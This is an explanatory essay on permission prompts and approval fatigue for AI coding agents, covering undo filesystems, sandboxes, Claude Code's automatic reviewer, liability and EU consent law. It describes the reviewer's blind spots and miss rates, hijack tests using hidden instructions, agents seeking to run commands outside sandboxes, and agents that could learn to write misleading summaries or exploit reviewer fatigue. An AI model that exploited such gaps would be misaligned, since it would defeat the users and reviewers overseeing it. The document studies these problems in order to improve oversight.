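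Warnings can work. Most people turn back at malware warnings, and retyping a line made people much more likely to notice that it had changed. But undo has an advantage even over a prompt that people read. The psychologist Donald Norman distinguishes slips, in which people do something they didn't intend, from mistakes, in which the intention itself is wrong. A prompt can catch a slip, but someone who wrongly believes a file is worthless will confirm the deletion. With undo, they can restore the file after they learn that they were wrong.

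Undo works only if the software keeps the old version, someone notices the error in time, and nobody else has built on the change. One reader of Aza Raskin's article described accidentally deleting other people's text in a shared editor. If someone has since typed in the same place, it isn't clear what undo should restore.

Undo fails when an action's effects have spread beyond the system that keeps the old version. A sender can't reliably remove an email from the recipient's computer. A developer can replace a leaked password, but can't take back data that someone has already used it to copy. If an agent cancels a colleague's computing job, the colleague can restart it but loses the hours it had already run.

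Delaying the action can help in some of these cases. Gmail's "undo send" holds a message for up to 30 seconds before sending it. That is enough to catch an error people notice just after clicking, but not one they discover the next morning. A longer delay would catch more errors but would also hold up urgent messages. A delay doesn't help if an agent sends the message while its user is at lunch.

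### A filesystem with undo for agents

Users of coding agents often have no dependable undo. Among the accident and attack reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users recovered, 31% involved an easy recovery, 29% a difficult one, and 40% permanent harm. Version control can't restore changes the developer never committed, it skips files the developer told it to ignore, and it keeps its history in a folder the agent can delete.

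Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that sits between the agent and the user's real files. It holds the agent's changes in a staging area and applies them to the real files only after the user accepts them. After each command, YoloFS also shows the agent which files changed and lets it return to an earlier state.

Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks before the agent opens a protected file. The prompt names the file, such as a private login key, instead of showing the command that would open it. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses access.

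The team tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. One command, a code formatter, also deleted documentation. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it mistook the damage for a normal part of the job. For example, it accepted a deployment script that copied the source code and then deleted the original folder.

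The original files were still safe in those three cases, but only if the user noticed the problem before accepting the changes. The experiment didn't test whether people would notice, because a program answered the prompts. Users could also approve a long list of changes at the end of a session without reading it, although the list at least shows what the commands did.

On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user interactions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and it completed nearly all the tasks either way. Codex with a sandbox also averaged 0.4. YoloFS covers only files, so it can't reverse a payment or a change to a database on another computer.

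### Which requests need a dialog?

Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012), in *How to Ask For Permission*, propose a guide for deciding how a phone should grant permissions:

1. If the user can easily undo the action, or abuse would merely be annoying, grant the permission automatically and show which app used it.
2. If the user starts the action or can alter it, build the permission into the task.
3. If neither applies, ask when the app needs the permission.
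4. If the app must act when the user can't answer, ask at installation. An app that erases messages from a stolen phone is one example.

A photo picker takes the second approach. Choosing three photos to share also gives the app permission to read them, so it doesn't need to ask separately. When Felt and colleagues applied the guide to 83 smartphone permissions, they could grant 55% automatically and build another 23% into the task. Only 16% needed a dialog and 6% an installation warning. They didn't test the resulting system with users.

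Coding agents can use similar distinctions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing whose agents can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. Unless the user turns on "autopilot", the agents need approval to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, because even a small edit there could change an agent's own permissions and could disable every later check.

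Felt and colleagues would have let software send notifications without asking the user, but they warn against automatic permission where many developers have a motive to abuse it. Websites turned out to have that motive. Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues report in *“Shhh...be quiet!”* (2021) that notification requests made up 74% of Chrome's permission prompts in March 2020. Users granted about 10% of those requests on desktop and 21% on Android.

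Google's solution was a "quiet" prompt that shows little more than a crossed-out bell and lets people continue browsing. When an early test used this design for every notification request, grants fell by 79% on desktop and 89% on Android. A quiet prompt is therefore close to a refusal, and using it everywhere would have blocked many notifications that people wanted.

Google instead limited it to people who had refused three consecutive requests within 28 days, and to websites with unusually high refusal rates. In an experiment with more than 40 million users, this reduced unnecessary actions on the prompts by up to 30%, while the share of requests people granted fell by less than 5%. Chrome still showed the normal prompt to 30% of visitors to the listed websites, so Google could tell when a site's requests had become more welcome.

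Chrome later replaced the three-refusals rule with a model that predicts whether a user will grant a request. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model's decisions to quiet a prompt were right 99% of the time. That figure may be too high if it counts every request the user didn't grant as correctly quieted, because 51% of survey respondents said they hadn't noticed the quiet prompt. Still, 84% found quieting at least moderately helpful, and 10% felt very or extremely uneasy about it.

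### What does an automatic reviewer miss?

In Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic describes it, the agent does not need review to read files, edit files inside the project, or take actions that the user's narrow rules allow. An automatic reviewer checks most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests.

The reviewer first runs a quick check that leans toward blocking, then a slower check that reconsiders only the actions the first one flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real overreach. With both stages, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of real overreach.

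That 17% comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite shared history. Better danger detection wouldn't solve this problem, because only the user knows what they meant. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous instructions like this one.

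The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Withholding these prevents a misleading explanation or a malicious web page from influencing the reviewer directly, but it also hides useful evidence. If an agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

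When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If there is no one to ask, the agent stops. These limits protect against an agent that keeps trying to do something forbidden, but not against a dangerous action that the reviewer approves the first time.

Wrongful blocks can add up in long sessions. At a rate of 0.4%, the reviewer would wrongly block an average of two in every 500 harmless actions. About 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

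The results against deliberate attacks are better, though the reviewer may not be the only reason. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the same kind of agent without permission checks, so the models were already resisting nearly all of them.

Automatic review also takes decisions away from the user, often without giving a reason. When the first stage allows an action, it produces only a one-word answer. Users can read and change the rules about what to block and which servers to trust, but not the fixed instructions for interpreting their consent. Someone who never opens the settings in effect accepts Anthropic's view of which risks are worth taking.

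### Limiting the damage

A sandbox can limit the damage when both the user and the reviewer miss a problem, but its designer has to know what the task requires. Zhong and colleagues found that some sandboxes blocked legitimate tests and builds, and the agent then asked to run the command outside the sandbox. An agent can still delete files or leak passwords that are inside the sandbox.

Software should refuse when almost no answer from the user would make the action acceptable. Chrome, for example, blocks people from continuing past certificate errors on certain sites. Similarly, auto mode's reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outside parties, so a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. That takes more effort than pressing "yes", but it still lets the user proceed if the refusal is wrong. A wrong refusal that can't be bypassed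 can do harm, as the hospital alert for warfarin did.

Designers can combine these options. For example, an agent could work in a sandbox, keep its file changes reversible, and ask only before sending the result to someone else. The table gives a starting point for each type of action.

| Option | Can someone reverse it? | Possible loss | Who bears the loss? | Does only the user know the answer? | Example |
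|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act silently | Yes, or it changes nothing | Trivial | The user | No | Listing files |
| Act with undo | Yes, while the old version exists | Small to large | The user | Sometimes, but they can correct it later | Editing a document |
| Delay | Only before the delay ends | Moderate | The user or a recipient | Often | Sending an email |
| Ask | No | Large | Mainly the user | Yes | Buying a nonrefundable ticket |
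| Use an automatic reviewer | Often not | Moderate to large | The user or others | No, the action itself shows the danger | Running a command that disables security logs |
| Use a sandbox | Yes, if it holds only copies | Large without the sandbox | The user or others | No | Testing unfamiliar code |
| Refuse | No | Severe | Often other people | No, their approval wouldn't make it acceptable | Posting customers' passwords publicly |

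## Whom does a reflexive approval protect?

A reflexive approval does little to protect the user, and it protects the developer less than it might seem to. The user had a chance to refuse, and a log can show what was on the screen. But in much of the United States, a product can be legally defective even if the injured person ignored a clear warning. Under EU data-protection law, a click isn't valid consent if the request was vague or hidden.

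### What does the user still have?

A prompt that people read can protect them from harm, give them a say in what happens, and record what they agreed to. When nobody reads it, some of these benefits are lost but others remain.

When people approve prompts by reflex, the prompts mostly stop protecting them from harm. Anthropic's testers, for example, approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A person who approves everything would be just as safe with no prompts, and would save time.

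Whether the user still has a say is harder to judge. A developer may decide that reading every command takes too long and approve them all. That developer has chosen to trust the agent, but not to delete a particular folder. Gaubert, for example, agreed to a cleanup but never chose to lose 29 worktrees. Someone who approves purely out of habit may not even have decided to trust the agent. In both cases the user can still refuse, but that doesn't help until they look at a request.

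Of the purposes an approval serves, record-keeping suffers least when the user approves by reflex. A log can show the command, the time and the answer, which helps people work out what went wrong. It is good evidence of what the software displayed, but not of what the user understood. Others can also use it against the user. An employee might search the log to find out which files are gone, while the employer might use the same entry to show who authorized the deletion.

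### Can a US manufacturer rely on its warning?

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Courts often draw on the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of legal principles, which are binding only where a court has adopted them. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a product can be defective because its warnings are inadequate, meaning that reasonable warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product isn't reasonably safe without them. Its design can also be defective, even if its warnings are good.

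A comment in an earlier version, from 1965, let a seller who gave a warning assume that people would read and heed it, so a product that was safe for anyone who followed the warning wasn't defective. The Restatement (Third) rejects this approach. When a manufacturer can reasonably remove a danger by changing the design, it must do so instead of relying on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. One reason given is that users are likely to be inattentive.

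In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court upheld a jury's finding that a tire was defective, even though the plaintiffs accepted that its warning was adequate. Roberto Martinez was mounting the 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch rim when it exploded. A prominent label warned never to do this and showed a worker flying through the air. Martinez's family argued that a stronger bead, the wire-reinforced edge that holds a tire to its rim, would have prevented the explosion. Competitors were using such a design by the early 1980s, and Goodrich adopted it for some of its own tires in 1991, a year after making this one.

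Martinez had just taken a 16-inch tire off the same rim, so he believed the rim was 16 inches too. Reading the label again wouldn't have corrected that belief, just as Grigorev would have learned nothing new from a prompt showing "terraform destroy". A better tire bead would have worked whatever size Martinez thought the rim was.

The Texas court still treated warnings as one factor for a jury to weigh, and the safer design must be practical and leave the product useful. In Compliance Magazine quotes the legal scholar David Owen's view that a user who ignores a warning should ordinarily not recover damages if the danger was evident, ignoring the warning was a substantial cause of the harm, and the manufacturer had no simple way or apparent reason to design the danger out.

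A manufacturer can't protect itself just by warning about everything, either. Eugene Cotton, a construction worker, suffered severe burns when propane leaked from used cylinders and caught fire. Investigators found 35 cylinders with their valves wide open. The label said the gas was flammable, but Cotton argued that it should also have said, among other things, that propane was explosive and that users should close the valves. Judge Williams (1988), in *Eugene A. Cotton, Appellant, v. Buckeye Gas Products Company*, replied that extra warnings seem in hindsight to have almost no downside, but "each extra item dilutes the punch of every other item." The federal appeals court, applying Virginia law, ruled for the gas supplier. It also found that more warnings wouldn't have changed Cotton's behavior, since he had already ignored an instruction to close the valves.

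Other courts have made similar arguments. Bexis, a law blogger, quotes a 2008 decision in which California's Supreme Court said that requiring warnings in all instances would "invite mass consumer disregard and ultimate contempt for the warning process", which is much the same problem as confirmation fatigue.

It is still hard to predict which warnings a jury will consider adequate. Twerski and Henderson, who led the drafting of the Restatement (Third), call failure to warn "a doctrine in distress". They had earlier complained that plaintiffs could get such claims to a jury with little more than rhetoric.

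These cases suggest how a court might reason about an AI agent, though none of them involves one. If an agent permanently deletes files after a one-line prompt, and moving them to the trash would have been easy, the developer's position looks a lot like Goodrich's. The developer has a much better argument if the user saw the price of a nonrefundable ticket and clicked "buy", because no change to the agent can make the airline give a refund.

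The analogy may also fail. The rule Texas follows covers physical harm to people or their property, and a court might not count a lost week of work. The court might not treat an agent as a product, and the terms of use may limit what users can claim. The Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), calls methods for attributing responsibility for agents' failures "still nascent".

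### When does a click count as consent in the EU?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to have a legal basis for using personal data, and consent is one such basis. People must consent to a specific purpose, with the relevant information available, through a clear and deliberate act. Silence, a pre-ticked box and scrolling don't count. Swiping a bar across the screen can count if the organization has clearly told the person what the swipe means. The organization must be able to show that it obtained consent, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it.

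In their guidance on consent, European regulators acknowledge that people who receive many requests a day stop reading them. They call this a particular risk because consent usually permits something that would otherwise be unlawful. They expect the organizations that ask for consent to solve the problem, and mention letting people express their choice through browser settings. They also give the example of a company that tests its request on panels of customers until the customers understand it.

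These rules make a reflexive click less useful to an organization that asked badly. If the information was vague or buried in the terms and conditions, the consent is invalid however many people clicked. But the rules mostly cover how the organization asks, not whether the person pays attention. An organization that asks clearly and gets a click has probably obtained valid consent even if the person read nothing, because it has no practical way to tell.

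An agent's permission prompt is usually there to get the user's approval for an action. If a salesperson lets an agent upload a customer list, the click shows that the salesperson approved the upload. It can't count as the customers' consent, so the upload needs another legal basis.

### Will the EU get rid of cookie banners?

Cookie banners are the most familiar result of these consent rules, and the EU has not yet agreed how to reduce them. The European Commission proposed a solution in November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. According to Euronews (2026), people would have been able to accept or refuse with one click, and websites would have had to wait six months before asking again. Browsers would also have sent people's preferences to websites automatically, so that people could set them once. Critics worried that this would give new gatekeepers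 control over consent.

PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, removed the browser signal from its draft in June 2026 after lobbying in which Google played a central role. Max Schrems of the privacy group noyb accused Google and some governments of being determined to keep the banners.

The signal was still missing from the negotiating position that the Council of the EU settled on October 21 and announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council instead wants to exempt some cookies from consent, including those that provide a service, measure a site's audience or keep the user's device secure. None of this is law yet. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) says that the European Parliament expects to adopt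 its own position in February 2027, after which the two institutions must negotiate.

The exemptions would spare people questions that seldom matter to them, much as removing needless alarms helps operators in a control room. But people would still have to answer each site's request to track them for advertising, where a standing refusal would have saved the most clicks.

### What does Article 14 require?

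Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

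A coding agent on a developer's laptop would not normally be high-risk, but an agent that rejects job applicants probably would be. If a recruiter approved 200 rejections in ten minutes, the company could show that the recruiter had been able to override each one, but it would have trouble showing that the oversight was effective.

Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since knowing about problems with agents didn't seem to make developers more careful. Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that rules such as Article 14 list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether people can realistically do it at every decision.

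These requirements don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The National Law Review (July 2026) gives both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

### Does the user become a scapegoat?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who supervise automated systems often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Elish compares them to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver, but a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and the company behind it at the expense of the nearest person.

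One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft while trying to fly it by hand. Much of the public discussion blamed the pilots. Elish points out that automation had left pilots with less practice flying by hand, then returned control to this crew at the most confusing moment.

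An approval prompt could do the same thing to an agent's user. People who would otherwise say that the agent deleted the files can say that the user approved the deletion. The comparison is strongest when the user had no realistic way to judge the request, as with a command that runs an unseen script. It is weaker when the prompt reads "Delete all 29 folders, including unsaved work" and the user has plenty of time, because that user has far more control than the pilots did.

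Ben Green criticizes the people who write the rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect of them. The policies also do harm, because promising human oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable without fixing its faults. Green would require government agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works.

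An AI company could meet a similar standard by measuring how many planted dangerous requests its users catch before it describes those users as a safeguard. But Green was writing about governments, whose algorithms affect people who often can't go elsewhere, while a developer can usually choose another coding agent. Companies also don't seem to need prompts to make agents acceptable, since Claude Code now relies on an automatic reviewer by default. That reviewer could also give false reassurance.

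### What can be said for asking anyway?

Even careless people stop some harm. Anthropic's testers refused some of the dangerous commands, and people asked to approve each action in Yan's experiment stopped more than half of the overreach. It is therefore too strong to say that prompts in general protect neither side, though this is nearly true for someone who approves everything.

Prompts also let people refuse for reasons no developer could know. An automatic reviewer that can detect an attempt to upload passwords has no way to detect that the user promised a colleague not to touch a certain folder. Some people also say they read the prompts. Removing prompts because other people ignore them would take information and control away from those who use them.

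But counting every answered prompt as a review would be a mistake. A company can keep prompts for the people who want them and design everything else as if nobody will read them.

### Who should do the checking?

In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues write that having people approve every action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions. They want people to make decisions at defined points instead, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. They cite OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that asked users to confirm actions with real consequences, required them to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

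Bengio and colleagues report that both Anthropic and Perplexity call approval fatigue a core vulnerability. They also cite a Google DeepMind paper in which researchers expect attackers to cause fatigue on purpose or to hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary. Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell agents and would benefit if customers agreed to be prompted less often. However, the experiments on repeated warnings support the same conclusion, and most of the researchers who ran them were not selling agents.

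The Consensus also recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This works only if someone measures reliability independently. If the evidence is a long history of approvals that people gave by reflex, the agent will gain autonomy even though users weren't checking its actions.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a related danger in training. A developer that treats approvals as a sign of success may train its agents to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. Those approvals then become training data for the next version. They present this as a possibility and don't show that it has happened. If it did, reflexive approvals would also mislead the developer by making a bad agent look like a good one.

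Their main complaint is that oversight falls almost entirely on users, who must pursue their own goals while judging the agent's accuracy and safety. They argue that this makes users worse at oversight over time, because they lose practice at the underlying task. The evidence that this happens with agents is still thin. It includes developers' own accounts and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, but there is apparently no long-term study of people who approve agents' actions.

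One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to approve actions while a plan is under way. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools would help, but doubt that any interface can make up for hours of continuous reviewing.

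They therefore want employers to share the responsibility by giving reviewers time and training, dropping productivity targets that reward quick approvals, and not assigning reviews to anyone who benefits from an approval. A bank could follow the last recommendation by having a second employee approve an agent's payments, but a developer working alone can't, because the person reading the prompt also wants the work finished.
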